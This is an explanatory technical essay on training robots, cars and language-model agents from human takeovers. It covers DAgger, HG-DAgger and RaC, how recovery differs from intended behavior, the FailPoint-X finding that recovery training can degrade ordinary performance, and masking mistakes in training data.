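# Recovery Behavior and Intended Behavior in Learning from Human Takeovers

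## Takeovers as training data

Learning from human takeovers is a way to train robots, cars and software agents. A person watches the system being trained, called the learner, takes control when something goes wrong and hands control back afterward. Engineers then train the learner on the record of what the person did. A takeover, which many papers call an "intervention", happens when a person takes control from the learner while it is acting. With this method, nobody has to demonstrate the whole task repeatedly, and the data come from situations where the learner fails. However, the person taking over starts from a situation they would probably never have got into on their own.

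Suppose a driver sits behind the wheel of a car that keeps itself in its lane. On a long bend, the car drifts toward the outer line. The driver grabs the wheel, steers back to the middle, waits until the car has settled and lets go. The log now holds a few seconds of human steering, which begin after the car has already drifted off center.

### States, policies and rewards

A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the car's position in its lane, its heading, its speed, and the curve of the road ahead. An action is what the car does at one time step, here a steering angle and a speed. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward is a number attached to each step that is higher when the car drives better.

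*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) combines these pieces in a standard Markov decision process. The task lasts a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. At each step the policy picks an action and receives a reward, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is its average total reward.

A good reward function for driving is hard to write down. Most people can demonstrate good lane keeping, but few could say how to weigh ten centimeters of drift against a jerk of the wheel. Imitation learning avoids this problem by training the learner on an expert's behavior. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into behavior cloning, which copies behavior directly by fitting a policy that predicts what the expert did in each state, and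 inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward the expert seems to pursue. If a driver slows before every bend, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which slowing is a sensible choice, perhaps one that penalizes sideways acceleration. A car trained to maximize that reward can then slow for a bend sharper than any in the log.

### Why a cloned policy drifts

One of the earliest driving systems trained by imitation already had the problem that takeovers are meant to solve. ALVINN was a small neural network that used camera images to steer a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1990 *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how it learned in about five minutes from a person at the wheel. Because the person drove down the center of the road, the training images didn't show how to return to it. Pomerleau created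 the missing examples with software that shifted and rotated each image 14 times, by up to 1.25 meters and 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be off course. The software then calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

The general name for the problem is covariate shift, a difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner encounters when it acts. In most machine learning, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next input. But when a car steers slightly wrong, it changes what its camera sees next. The car is now a little off center, where it has fewer training examples, so its next error is likely to be bigger.

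Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound on the damage in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. The first error can come at any of the T steps, and the policy may then do badly for all the remaining steps. It can therefore take up to T²ε extra bad steps on average. For a drive of 600 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that comes to 360 bad steps, where independent errors would give an average of 0.6. This is a worst case, and errors do less damage on an ordinary road, but some problems do behave this way.

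More demonstrations of the same sort may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a track in a racing game and trained a model to imitate the steering. Adding more laps to the training data did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were much alike and included almost no examples of recovering from mistakes.

Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic growth comes partly from how people measured the error. Training the cloned policy with logarithmic loss, which penalizes it more the less probability it gave the expert's action, can reduce the dependence on the horizon to linear. This holds when the expert is deterministic, the learner's class of policies can represent the expert exactly, and the same policy is used at every time step. In that setting, no interactive method can do better without further assumptions.

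Steering is harder to learn this way because steering angles are continuous, so a learner never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. Policies that commit to short sequences of actions, or that generate actions by a random denoising process, did better in their simulations, and plain cloning is safe if the expert's own trajectories are spread widely enough. In an unstable system, however, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations avoids the exponential growth. For a car at least, it therefore still matters to have a human label the correct action in the states the learner reaches.

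### DAgger: ask the expert about every state

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method Ross and colleagues proposed for getting those answers. For the lane-keeping car it would go like this:

1. The driver drives normally. The program records states and actions and fits a first policy.
2. That policy drives the car. For every state it reaches, the driver supplies the steering they would have chosen, while the learner's own steering continues to move the car.
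3. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. The loop returns to step 2 for as many rounds as needed, and the engineers keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

In one variant, the car sometimes executes the expert's action in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise spend its time in states that a better one will never visit. Ross and colleagues used the plain version for their kart, which no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

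DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, plus a constant. Here u is the most harm, counted in bad steps, that one wrong action can cause if the expert drives from then on. If a wrong steering command causes five bad steps' worth of harm before a good driver steadies the car, the 360 bad steps in the earlier example become 3. But ε now means the error of the best available policy in the states that the successive learners visited, which is harder to keep small than the earlier ε, the error on the expert's own laps.

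The guarantee assumes that some policy in the learner's class predicts the expert well in all those states, and that the expert answers wherever the learner goes. The fitting procedure must be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. u must also be small, which depends on the road as much as on the driver. On a wide empty road a half-meter drift matters little, but beside a cliff u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the bound for cloning. The finite-data version of the theorem requires on the order of T² rounds, or hundreds of thousands for a 600-step drive. Fifteen were enough for the kart, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method works than for deciding how long to run it.

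*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the benefit of having more labels from the benefit of where they are collected, using a robot that fetches objects from a pile. Cloning from 26,373 labels gave 66.7% success, cloning from 111,555 gave 78.8%, and DAgger with the same number reached 90.7%. By these figures, about half the total gain came from the number of labels and half from where they were collected. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) supports the second effect with a proof that a DAgger variant beats cloning wherever errors are easy to recover from, when labeling effort is counted per state instead of per demonstration.

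DAgger is still used in its original form mainly where the expert is a program. In *GN0* (2026), a robot navigation project, a planner with access to the right answer relabels every state the robot visits. Unlike a planner, a person asked to steer a car that is not responding to the wheel may well become tired and confused.

### HG-DAgger: keep only what the human drove

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that people give worse labels when they lack full control, so they changed the DAgger procedure. In their "human-gated" (HG) version, the learner drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes sole control, keeps it for as long as they like, and hands it back when the car is safe again.

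The human has in mind a permitted set of states. A gate g equals 0 while the car is inside this set and 1 while it is outside. The learner controls the car when g is 0, and the human controls it when g is 1. The program stores the state and the human's action only when g is 1. After each round, it adds these pairs to the earlier data and retrains the learner, as in DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a task much like the running example. A real car had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. The driver took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. In the tests on the car, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's had one of each, and HG-DAgger's had none. There were only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result more as a reason for further trials than as proof. They also warn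 that the method does not suit tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react in time. Watching also takes work, as *TimelyDAgger* (2026) points out in arguing for systems that decide when to call the expert.

Suppose the car drives for 600 steps and the driver holds the wheel for 50 of them. DAgger would have collected the driver's preferred steering for all 600 states on the car's route. HG-DAgger stores 50 pairs and leaves out the other 550 steps, including the seconds when the car was drifting and the driver had not yet taken over. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) criticize most takeover methods for ignoring the steps where nobody stepped in, even though the decision to leave the car alone suggests that its driving was good enough.

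A driver who doesn't take over may consider the car's behavior good enough but not right. Suppose the car always sits 30 centimeters too close to the outer line. The driver dislikes this, but it isn't dangerous or worth grabbing the wheel for. Under DAgger, the driver would label each step with a small correction toward the center. HG-DAgger collects labels only when the driver takes over, so it would get none for this error.

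HG-DAgger gets examples of ordinary driving from the demonstrations it starts with. In the car experiment, these provided 10,000 labels, and five rounds of takeovers then added up to 2,000 each, so close to half of the final training set came from takeovers. Kelly and colleagues intended the demonstrations to set the path and the takeovers to bring the car back to it. This depends on good demonstrations that cover the road the car will drive. If there are too few, or if the driver's wishes have changed since, only the takeovers can supply what is missing.

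### What an escape can tell about ordinary driving

Pomerleau knew how the van should drive and worked out the recoveries from that. A learner with takeover data has to reason in the other direction. From a sharp turn away from the line, perhaps with some braking, it has to infer how the driver wants the car to behave in the middle of the lane under ordinary conditions.

Escapes are hard to replace as training data for recovery. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), robots trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations had a recovery success rate of zero when they started from failed configurations. Adding 300 ordinary demonstrations by people left the rate at zero, while adding 50 robot recoveries raised it to 52.5%. *RoboRecover* (2026) reports, across two sets of simulated tasks, that high success from ordinary starts does not guarantee recovery after a deviation. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), two rounds of takeovers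 on a set of seven tasks improved policies more than additional complete demonstrations did. With software deciding when to hand control back, the takeovers also took about 74% less additional recording time.

These numbers are all success rates, however, so a car that swerves unpleasantly several times but reaches its destination counts as a success. They also don't show how an engineer should divide effort between the two kinds of data. *Learning to Fold* (2026), by the winner of the online round of a 2026 clothes-folding robot contest, describes collecting takeovers on the hardest starting positions and giving the human steps the highest weight in training. The starts in the final were mostly easier than expected, and the entrant came to suspect that improving clean folds from easy starts would have scored higher. This is one person's hindsight, without a controlled comparison, but the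 trade-off between the two kinds of data is real.

The human steps also vary in kind. Kelly and colleagues call the whole takeover a "recovery trajectory", but a driver may either return to the lane center before continuing or continue from the bad position. People also keep control for too long. *AutoIntervene* notes that a takeover that ends at the press of a button can run past the recovery into states the policy already handles, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) observes that long stretches of expert control may lead far from the states the learner would visit. These extra steps don't help teach recovery, but they may be the most useful part of the segment for learning about ordinary driving, since the driver is by then driving normally.

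Takeovers also don't always show the best way to recover. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained. According to a reference policy trained to convergence, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A robot that copied the human actions exactly, as if they came from the ideal expert in DAgger, would learn a fair number of mistakes.

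Research in three fields is relevant to what a learner can infer from such data. Robot-learning researchers develop the training methods and measure how policies behave after training on takeovers. Researchers in shared autonomy, where a human and a machine control a system together, try to infer what a person wants while the machine's actions are influencing what that person does. Driving researchers study what prompts people to take back control from automation, how quickly they respond, and how long they take to drive normally again.

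## Recovery, correction and intended behavior told apart

A five-second takeover can contain several kinds of behavior, and only some of them are relevant to how the human wants the task done. Intended behavior here means what the human would have wanted the system to do from the start if nothing had gone wrong. Going through a takeover in order helps to find any intended behavior in the log.

### The parts of a takeover

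In the example of the car drifting toward the outer line on a long bend, the pre-takeover segment is the car's own steps just before the driver grabs the wheel. These steps show what the driver didn't want, but it is hard to tell where the trouble began. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) labels a final fraction of the learner's steps as bad and all the earlier ones as "good enough", because the human watched those without stepping in. Even someone who studies a recording afterward may not find an exact moment. In *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an annotator reviewed a simulated robot's failures and marked an interval for each, from the earliest frame at which the failure might have begun to a frame by which it had certainly happened. The target length was 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds.

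The trigger is whatever makes the human step in at that moment. In the *Q-OIL* user study, people usually took over after a stretch of steps in which the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had slipped back. Single bad actions did not explain the timing. By the reference policy's estimates, the robot's actions were about as good in the states where people stepped in as in the states where they didn't. Korkmaz and Bıyık include the difficulty of taking over in their model, so that when it is high, people step in only if they expect to make a large difference. A trigger is therefore evidence that the human expected something bad enough to be worth the effort of preventing, but much weaker evidence of what they would have liked instead.

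The human's first reaction comes next, and it is often late and too strong. A hard jerk of the wheel may reflect how late the driver noticed the drift more than how they like to steer. Spencer and colleagues point out that the human may choose good actions while the car is still in a bad state. Their method can therefore mark the first part of the human's segment as undesirable while the learner still copies the actions in it.

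The driver then makes a recovery, a correction, or both in turn. In a recovery, they bring the car back to a familiar state from which it can resume the task. This reveals a destination, such as the middle of the lane, but the path there depends heavily on where the car was when they took over. In a correction, they continue the current sub-task from the bad state without first returning to a familiar one. For example, a driver whose car has swung too wide while overtaking might finish overtaking from there. This reveals what they want to achieve next. The later steps of a correction can look much like ordinary driving.

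Finally, the human hands control back. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) bases its training method on the intuition that people take over when a robot struggles to enter a delicate stage of a task, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, and let go once they have moved the arm to where the robot is likely to succeed. If so, when they hand back control depends on the robot's skill as well as on what they want. A driver may let go while the car is still 20 centimeters off center because they trust it to correct the rest.

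Other papers divide takeovers differently. Li and colleagues use "recovery" for a whole takeover that ends with the task completed, so their recoveries include corrections and ordinary task steps. In *EgoRecovery*, annotators mark the point in each recording where corrective motion ends and ordinary execution resumes, and a gate is later trained on these labels to detect when the robot needs to recover. *RoboRecover* uses a split close to the one here, but no human controls the robot. In "reversion", the robot restarts from a point 30 steps earlier, while in "correction", a separate policy takes over for 30 steps from the bad state.

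### RaC's definitions and rules

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines recovery and correction formally. Suppose a human takes over at step t and acts for k steps, and the engineers already have a set of full demonstrations, each H steps long.

- The segment is a recovery if its final state lies within the distribution of states that the demonstrations visited from step 0 to step t.
- It is a correction if its final state lies within the distribution of states that the demonstrations visited from step t + 1 to step H.

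For example, a robot trying to put a hanger into a shirt collar may push it against the fabric. The operator can then make a recovery by pulling the hanger back to a position above the shirt, or a correction by working it into the collar from where it is.

The definitions depend only on where the segment ends, so a gentle return and a violent one both count as recoveries. They also compare the robot with the demonstrators by elapsed time. If the robot stalls at the collar for so long that a demonstrator would already have hung up the shirt, and an operator then pushes the hanger straight in, the segment ends in a state that the demonstrations reached before step t, so it would count as a recovery. The definitions make more sense if t stands for progress through the task instead of elapsed time.

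Hu and colleagues want robots to learn recovery because it is often easier than the task itself. Backing the hanger away from the shirt needs less precision than inserting it, because the hanger can start an attempt almost anywhere above the shirt but must end up in one particular place. Backing away also lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 60%, the chance that three attempts all fail is only 6.4%.

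Operators in RaC follow two rules:

1. After taking over, they first return the robot to a familiar state and then perform a correction that completes the current sub-task.
2. When the takeover ends, the whole episode ends.

Software draws a heat map over the camera image to show operators where to go back to, marking where the grippers spent their time in the initial demonstrations. The second rule saves recording time for the earlier sub-tasks. If the robot carried on after a takeover, it would enter the later sub-tasks from states that it and the human had produced together, which it might rarely reach alone.

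These rules limit what anyone can infer about the operators' wishes. An operator who pulls the hanger back may be doing it only because the first rule requires it. The second rule ends the recording before any ordinary operation that might have followed. Neither limit is a flaw for Hu and colleagues, whose purpose was to make robots finish tasks more often. They say that recovery segments are not the best way to complete a sub-task and may even undo progress on it.

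### What the takeovers achieved and contained

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on a two-armed robot that hung up shirts, sealed airtight containers and packed a burger into a takeout box. They also tested it in simulation on a fourth task, assembling three parts. On shirt hanging, the policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. The earlier ALOHA Unleashed project reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours, assuming one minute each. With 60 trials, the 95% interval around RaC's rate runs from about 66% to 87%, so the two success rates are effectively the same, but RaC used far less data. The project page for *RaC* (2025) also has an uncut recording of a 60-trial evaluation with 48 successes, or 80%.

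Hu and colleagues base their claim of a tenfold saving in data on such comparisons with other laboratories, which used different robots. In their own laboratory, RaC needed at most half as much shirt-hanging data as training on full demonstrations. It also consistently beat their version of HG-DAgger, which did better than training on full demonstrations with the same amount of human data. The tenfold and twofold figures both measure savings over full demonstrations, so they don't show how much data RaC saves over ordinary takeovers.

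A smaller experiment on the simulated assembly task is more informative about what takeovers contain. Hu and colleagues labeled every frame of human control in four rounds of collection as recovery or correction. When operators were not told to go back first, they produced 3 to 10 frames of correction per frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell sharply in the later rounds. Under RaC's rules, operators produced only 1 to 2 frames of correction per frame of recovery.

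| Collection method | Recovery to correction | Recovery's share of human frames |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers without the "go back first" rule | 1:3 to 1:10 | 25% to 9% |
| RaC | 1:1 to 1:2 | 50% to 33% |

Left to themselves, these operators mostly continued the task from wherever the robot had got stuck, so we can't assume that takeovers mainly show people getting back to safety. Their data would give a learner many examples of finishing a job from an awkward position and few of backing out. This is one simulated task, and the proportions could be very different on a road, where a driver who has drifted out of lane can hardly continue without steering back. An engineer therefore has to measure how often each behavior occurs before deciding which bias to worry about.

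The mixture also affects how the trained robot behaves. In the simulated task, RaC's successful runs were longer on average than those of the other methods because they included retreats and new attempts. Across rounds of training, the success rate rose roughly in line with the number of recoveries in the successful runs. Presumably, though, a person hanging the shirt would prefer to insert the hanger on the first try.

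### Would the human have done this anyway?

One test for intended behavior is whether the human would have done the same thing if they had been in control throughout. In this hypothetical, the road, the other traffic and any accidents are the same, but the human drives from an ordinary start. The answer can differ between parts of the same takeover.

The sharp turn in a swerve back into the lane fails the test, because a driver in control throughout would have stayed near the middle and had no reason to swerve. The position it ends in passes, since that driver would have been there anyway. RaC's definitions are hard to apply to this case. A car in the middle of its lane looks much the same early and late in a drive, so a swerve that ends there could count as both a recovery and a correction. If the state includes the car's position along the road, the swerve counts as a correction, because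 the car has moved forward. The looser description of recovery as a return to a familiar state fits driving better.

Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked van, and the driver takes over and brakes as hard as possible. The learner didn't cause this emergency, and a driver in control throughout would have braked just as hard, so the takeover shows exactly what the driver wants a car to do. If the child had instead been standing at the curb in plain view for several seconds, the takeover would not show this, because a careful driver would have slowed down earlier and might never have needed to brake hard. The human's part of the log could be identical in both cases, so the learner would need the pre-takeover segment to tell them apart.

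Whether pulling onto the shoulder is intended behavior similarly depends on the cause. A driver would have stopped there anyway for a flat tire, but would have kept driving if a camera in the automated system had failed. A stop on the shoulder also fits neither of RaC's definitions unless some demonstration included one, because it ends the drive safely without resuming it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, also lists safe termination separately from recovery among the things a robot needs when it fails.

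Backing out of a mistake is a small part of how people do these tasks, even when no learner has caused the problem. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large collection of human-controlled robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in 3.68% of the episodes and a correction in 16.58%. Undoing a bad grasp therefore doesn't clearly fail the test, although a person would normally grip the object properly the first time.

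Going back doesn't always undo a grasp either. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes a robot whose grip slips on the cap of a vial. Returning the arm to its earlier pose doesn't put the cap back, and the threads may already be partly undone. A good recovery should change whatever caused the failure. Gao and colleagues add that a robot may miss a grasp because it misjudged the object's position, chose an unsuitable grip or moved too late. If nothing changes between attempts, the robot may repeat the same error. The calculation that three attempts rarely all fail then no longer holds, because it assumes that the attempts are independent.

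A lane change made out of preference comes closest to being fully intended behavior. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow truck takes the wheel and moves into the next lane. Nothing has gone wrong, and the driver would also have changed lanes if they had been driving all along. But they might have done it ten seconds earlier, before the car slowed down behind the truck.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a driver's preference can differ from their recorded actions. As a car slowed for two successive speed limits, its driver pressed the gas pedal four times, and after each press the car returned to its planned speed. The driver later said they had wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly. Replaying the four bursts of acceleration would not have done that. The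 paper's method instead stretches each intervention backward along the road by half its length, up to three seconds, to make up for the driver's delay. It then averages the result with the car's original speeds, to tone down overreactions, and smooths it. In a driving simulator, 43 participants were more satisfied with the adapted system than with the unadapted one, and they intervened less often. These results support learning from such takeovers, although the study didn't compare the method with simply copying the drivers' actions.

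The test is limited because people may not want a machine to drive the way they do. Schwager and colleagues cite some studies that found drivers prefer automation that resembles their own style, and others that found all drivers prefer a more defensive style. A driver who habitually follows too closely might be alarmed by a car that did the same. In such cases, what the driver would have done is only a stand-in for what they would have wanted the car to do.

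### The objection that every state has a right action

Someone could object that the whole distinction is a mistake. A driver who turns back from the outer line is doing what they want a car to do when it is near the outer line, and that surely counts as intended behavior. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A policy gives an action for every state, including the bad ones.
2. For every state, there is an action that the human would want the system to take.
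3. Intended behavior consists of all these wanted actions together.
4. During a takeover, the human performs the wanted action for the state they are in.
5. Therefore, a takeover is a sample of intended behavior.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 is roughly right, but a state often has more than one good action. In *Q-OIL*, the robot's final policy and the human supervisors often favored different actions in the same states, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. They were probably solving the task in different ways, such as by grasping an object from the left or from the right. The argument can allow for this by using a set of acceptable actions for each state.

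Step 3 is a choice to define intended behavior as including escapes from bad states, while the definition used here covers only what the human wanted from the start. The broader definition is coherent, since it is sensible to want a car to stay in the middle and steer back if it ever leaves.

Step 4 is a factual claim that is often false. By *Q-OIL*'s measure, people's actions were worse during takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations. Drivers react late, and RaC's operators go back because a rule requires it. An engineer who wants to treat takeovers as samples of intended behavior has to show that the human was acting well and freely.

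But if all four premises hold, the argument shows that recovery and intended behavior don't contradict each other. One policy can turn sharply at the edge of the lane and steer gently in the middle, and one set of wishes can explain both. DAgger relies on this when it trains on the actions an expert labels as right in the states the learner reaches. Copying the driver's sharp turn is a reasonable way to learn what to do at the edge.

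A driver's sharp turn back from the outer line may not show much about how they drive in the middle of the lane. Two drivers could steer back from the line in exactly the same way, even though in ordinary driving one holds the center of the lane at a steady speed while the other cuts across bends and speeds up on every straight. If they take over only near the outer line, their logs could be identical. In general, data that determine a policy's actions only in the bad states are compatible with any actions in the good states. Spencer and colleagues likewise note that learning a policy that is optimal everywhere requires asking the expert everywhere. They settle for learning behavior good enough that the expert doesn't step in.

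To infer how the driver would act in good states from how they act in bad ones, a learner needs a further assumption that connects the two. It might assume that the driver pursues the same reward in both, so that steering back to the middle suggests they prefer the middle to the edge. But the learner still can't infer from this how fast to drive or how gently to take a bend.

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so learning to turn sharply at the edge can also change how it steers in the middle, whether or not the evidence justifies that change. If a learner instead stored a separate action for each state in a table, training it on escapes would not affect its ordinary driving. Li and colleagues found that after they trained a robot on takeovers alone, it succeeded less often from ordinary starts.

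## What imitating recoveries does to ordinary behavior

Copying takeovers can harm a learner in two ways, even if nobody tries to infer a reward from them. The learner may get worse at the task when it starts from an ordinary state, and if the training data include the steps before the human took over, it may copy the mistake along with the repair. The best measurement of the first effect comes from a robot simulation, and most of the evidence on the second comes from language models.

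### The FailPoint-X experiment

When a policy improves after training on takeovers, some of the improvement may come simply from training for longer. Li and colleagues designed *FailPoint-X* to tell the two apart. They started with a single robot policy, a version of a neural network called π0.5 that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They had already trained it on 2,520 demonstrations of household tasks in a simulator. For the experiment they used ten tasks, such as putting a book into a desk caddy or opening a drawer, each at five levels of difficulty. It went like this:

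1. The policy attempted the tasks alone. A run counted as a failure if it hadn't finished within 1.5 times the average length of a demonstration. After screening, there were 629 failures, of which Li and colleagues set aside 384 for testing.
2. For nearly all of the other 245, a program picked ten random moments from the interval in which the annotator thought the failure had begun, and restored the simulator to exactly those states. An operator finished the task from each one with a SpaceMouse, a joystick that moves and rotates the robot's gripper. After an unsuccessful attempt, the operator tried again from the same moment.
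3. Li and colleagues trained one copy of the original policy on 2,320 of these takeovers, one on the old demonstrations and one on an even mix of the two. Each copy received the same number of updates.
4. They restarted every copy from the held-out failures and, separately, from 437 ordinary starts. Each run had 1,200 steps, or one minute, to finish the task.

The copy that trained only on old demonstrations is the control, because it had just as much extra training but saw no takeovers.

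| Further training | Success from held-out failures | Success from ordinary starts | Same, with a stricter time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Demonstrations (control) | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Takeovers | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Even mix of both | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

The failure column covers the 240 held-out failures at the three easier levels, and the other two columns cover all five levels. The stricter limit is 1.1 times the average demonstration length.

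The takeovers clearly taught the robot to recover: the gain over the control was 29.4 percentage points (95% interval 16.9 to 44.7). From the 154 failures where the original policy never recovered in three tries, the policy trained on takeovers succeeded in 46.8% of its runs and the control in 3.7%.

But success from ordinary starts fell by 30 points, with drops on all ten tasks. The control got no worse, so extra training was not harmful in itself. Across all five levels combined, the policy trained on takeovers finished the task 46.3% of the time from a failure and 14.0% of the time from an ordinary start. The most extreme case was standing two books upright on a shelf, where the policy succeeded in 86.1% of its runs from failures at the easier levels but in none of 36 runs from ordinary starts. The original policy had succeeded in 25% of runs from ordinary starts on that task.

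Mixing in demonstrations reduced the loss from 30.0 to 16.5 points but lowered recovery by 6.7 points. Under the stricter time limit, the mixed policy was hardly better than the one trained on takeovers alone.

### Missing states, forgetting and a slow joystick

At least three things could explain the loss, and they call for different remedies.

The takeovers all began partway through the task, after the robot had dropped the book or put it in the wrong place, and the operator then continued to the end. The data therefore cover the later stages well but contain few examples of the opening moves, such as the first reach toward an untouched book. This would fit the result for the two books, where the robot could usually finish a half-done task but could not do the whole task.

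Missing states alone can't explain why a policy gets worse at something it could already do. The original policy could make the opening moves, so training on takeovers must have changed how it made them, which researchers call forgetting. Li and colleagues froze most of the network and trained mainly a small set of added weights, but this did not protect the old behavior. Missing states also can't easily explain why the mixed version still lost 16.5 points, since about half of its training examples came from demonstrations that start at the beginning of the task.

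The third cause is the difference in input devices, which is unrelated to failure. People recorded the original demonstrations with virtual reality controllers, which allow large, fast movements. The takeovers used a SpaceMouse, whose settings capped each movement command at a quarter of the full range. In each direction of movement, 19% to 25% of the demonstration steps exceeded that cap. The policy trained on takeovers stayed close to the cap, so it had learned the SpaceMouse's limits along with the recoveries.

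The slower commands probably prevented the policy that imitated recoveries from succeeding in many runs. From ordinary starts, its typical successful run took 1.77 times the average length of a demonstration, compared with 1.00 times for the original policy. Of its 61 successes, 59 exceeded the stricter time limit. Even with the full minute, 73.5% of its runs ran out of time, compared with 42.8% for the original policy. Similarly, if someone supervised a car remotely with a game controller that turned the wheel only slowly, a car trained on their takeovers might learn to take every bend slowly, but this wouldn't show that the person prefers slow bends.

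A rough calculation suggests that slowness was only part of the problem. If training on takeovers had only slowed the policy down, by a factor of 1.77, its success rate after 1,200 steps should match the original policy's after about 680. The original policy had finished 23.8% of its runs by step 400 and 40.5% by step 800, so the predicted rate should be between those figures, but the actual rate was 14.0%. Even a threefold slowdown would predict 23.8%. The calculation assumes that every run slows down equally, which is probably not exactly true, and the factor of 1.77 comes only from runs that succeeded. Still, only a very large slowdown could account for the whole loss. Li and colleagues did not record the individual movements in these runs and stopped every run at 1,200 steps, so we can't tell from their data how many of the unfinished runs were merely slow.

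The experiment would have been easier to interpret with one more control, a set of ordinary demonstrations recorded by the same operator with the same joystick. Training on those would have shown whether the joystick or the takeovers themselves reduced success from ordinary starts.

There are other reasons for caution. Li and colleagues planned the recovery test in advance but call the test from ordinary starts exploratory. They adopted its one-minute limit after seeing some results, although the loss also appears under the stricter limit they had planned. They used one original policy and trained each copy only once. One author did all the takeovers and marked all the failures. A program chose when the takeovers began, and people who decide for themselves when to step in might produce a different mixture of states.

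The size of the loss may therefore be specific to this setup, but some loss is plausible whenever someone trains a capable policy on takeovers alone. An engineer who tests only recovery would miss it. It also makes sense to record takeovers with the same controls as the demonstrations, and to run tests long enough that the engineer can tell a slow robot from one that has lost the skill. Mixing in demonstrations is the simplest protection, and researchers have also tried reweighting the data.

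### Copying the mistake along with the repair

A takeover episode begins with the learner's mistake, so a learner that imitates the whole episode also imitates the mistake. HG-DAgger avoids this by storing only the steps the human controlled. *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) does the same while expanding ten human takeovers into a thousand artificial ones. A robot policy acts in a new scene until the robot makes contact with something, which the system treats as the sign of a mistake. The system then takes a recorded human recovery, shifts it to fit the object's new position and replays it. If the task succeeds, the system adds only the replayed recovery to the training data.

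Discarding the mistake works well if the current state contains everything the learner needs. A robot that can see its peg next to the hole can learn to move the peg over without knowing how the peg got there. Language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by writing commands and reading the output, are different because their state is the whole conversation so far. Suppose an agent runs a test in the wrong folder, gets an error message, lists the files and moves to the right folder. If an engineer deletes the first command and its error message, the agent has no reason to look for another folder, and the example can't teach it how to respond to the error.

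Masking keeps the mistake in view without making it something to copy. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and ordinary training raises the probability of each token in the example, given everything before it. With masking, the quantity to minimize becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability the model gives it. The mask mₜ is 0 for tokens in the faulty steps and 1 for tokens in the repair. The faulty command therefore adds nothing to the sum itself, but it remains part of the context for every token that follows. The agent learns what to do after running a test in the wrong folder, and training doesn't directly encourage it to go there.

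Deciding which steps to mask is fairly easy with a takeover log, because it records who was in control at each step. But not all of the learner's steps before a takeover are mistakes, so masking all of them also discards the good ones.

The worry behind masking is that if the examples show a wrong command in three out of ten similar situations, a perfect imitator will also give the wrong command three times out of ten. The first large controlled test with language models had more encouraging results.

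### Mistakes in pretraining data

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Physics of Language Models* that people usually delete their mistakes before publishing instead of leaving them in with corrections. Language models therefore get little practice in correcting themselves midway. To study this, the researchers used a program to generate school-level math problems, each with a solution in short steps. The main error in these problems is starting to calculate a quantity before finding the other quantities it depends on. The program could insert such errors anywhere in a solution and follow each one immediately with the correct step.

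They then trained models from scratch on these solutions and compared them with models trained on the same amount of text without errors. The models trained on errors and corrections solved more problems. Within a reasonable range, more errors gave better results, even though the solutions were longer and the models therefore saw fewer problems. Even when about half of the steps in the training solutions had an inserted error, the models wrote correct solutions most of the time and only occasionally had to correct an error. Masking the errors was unnecessary.

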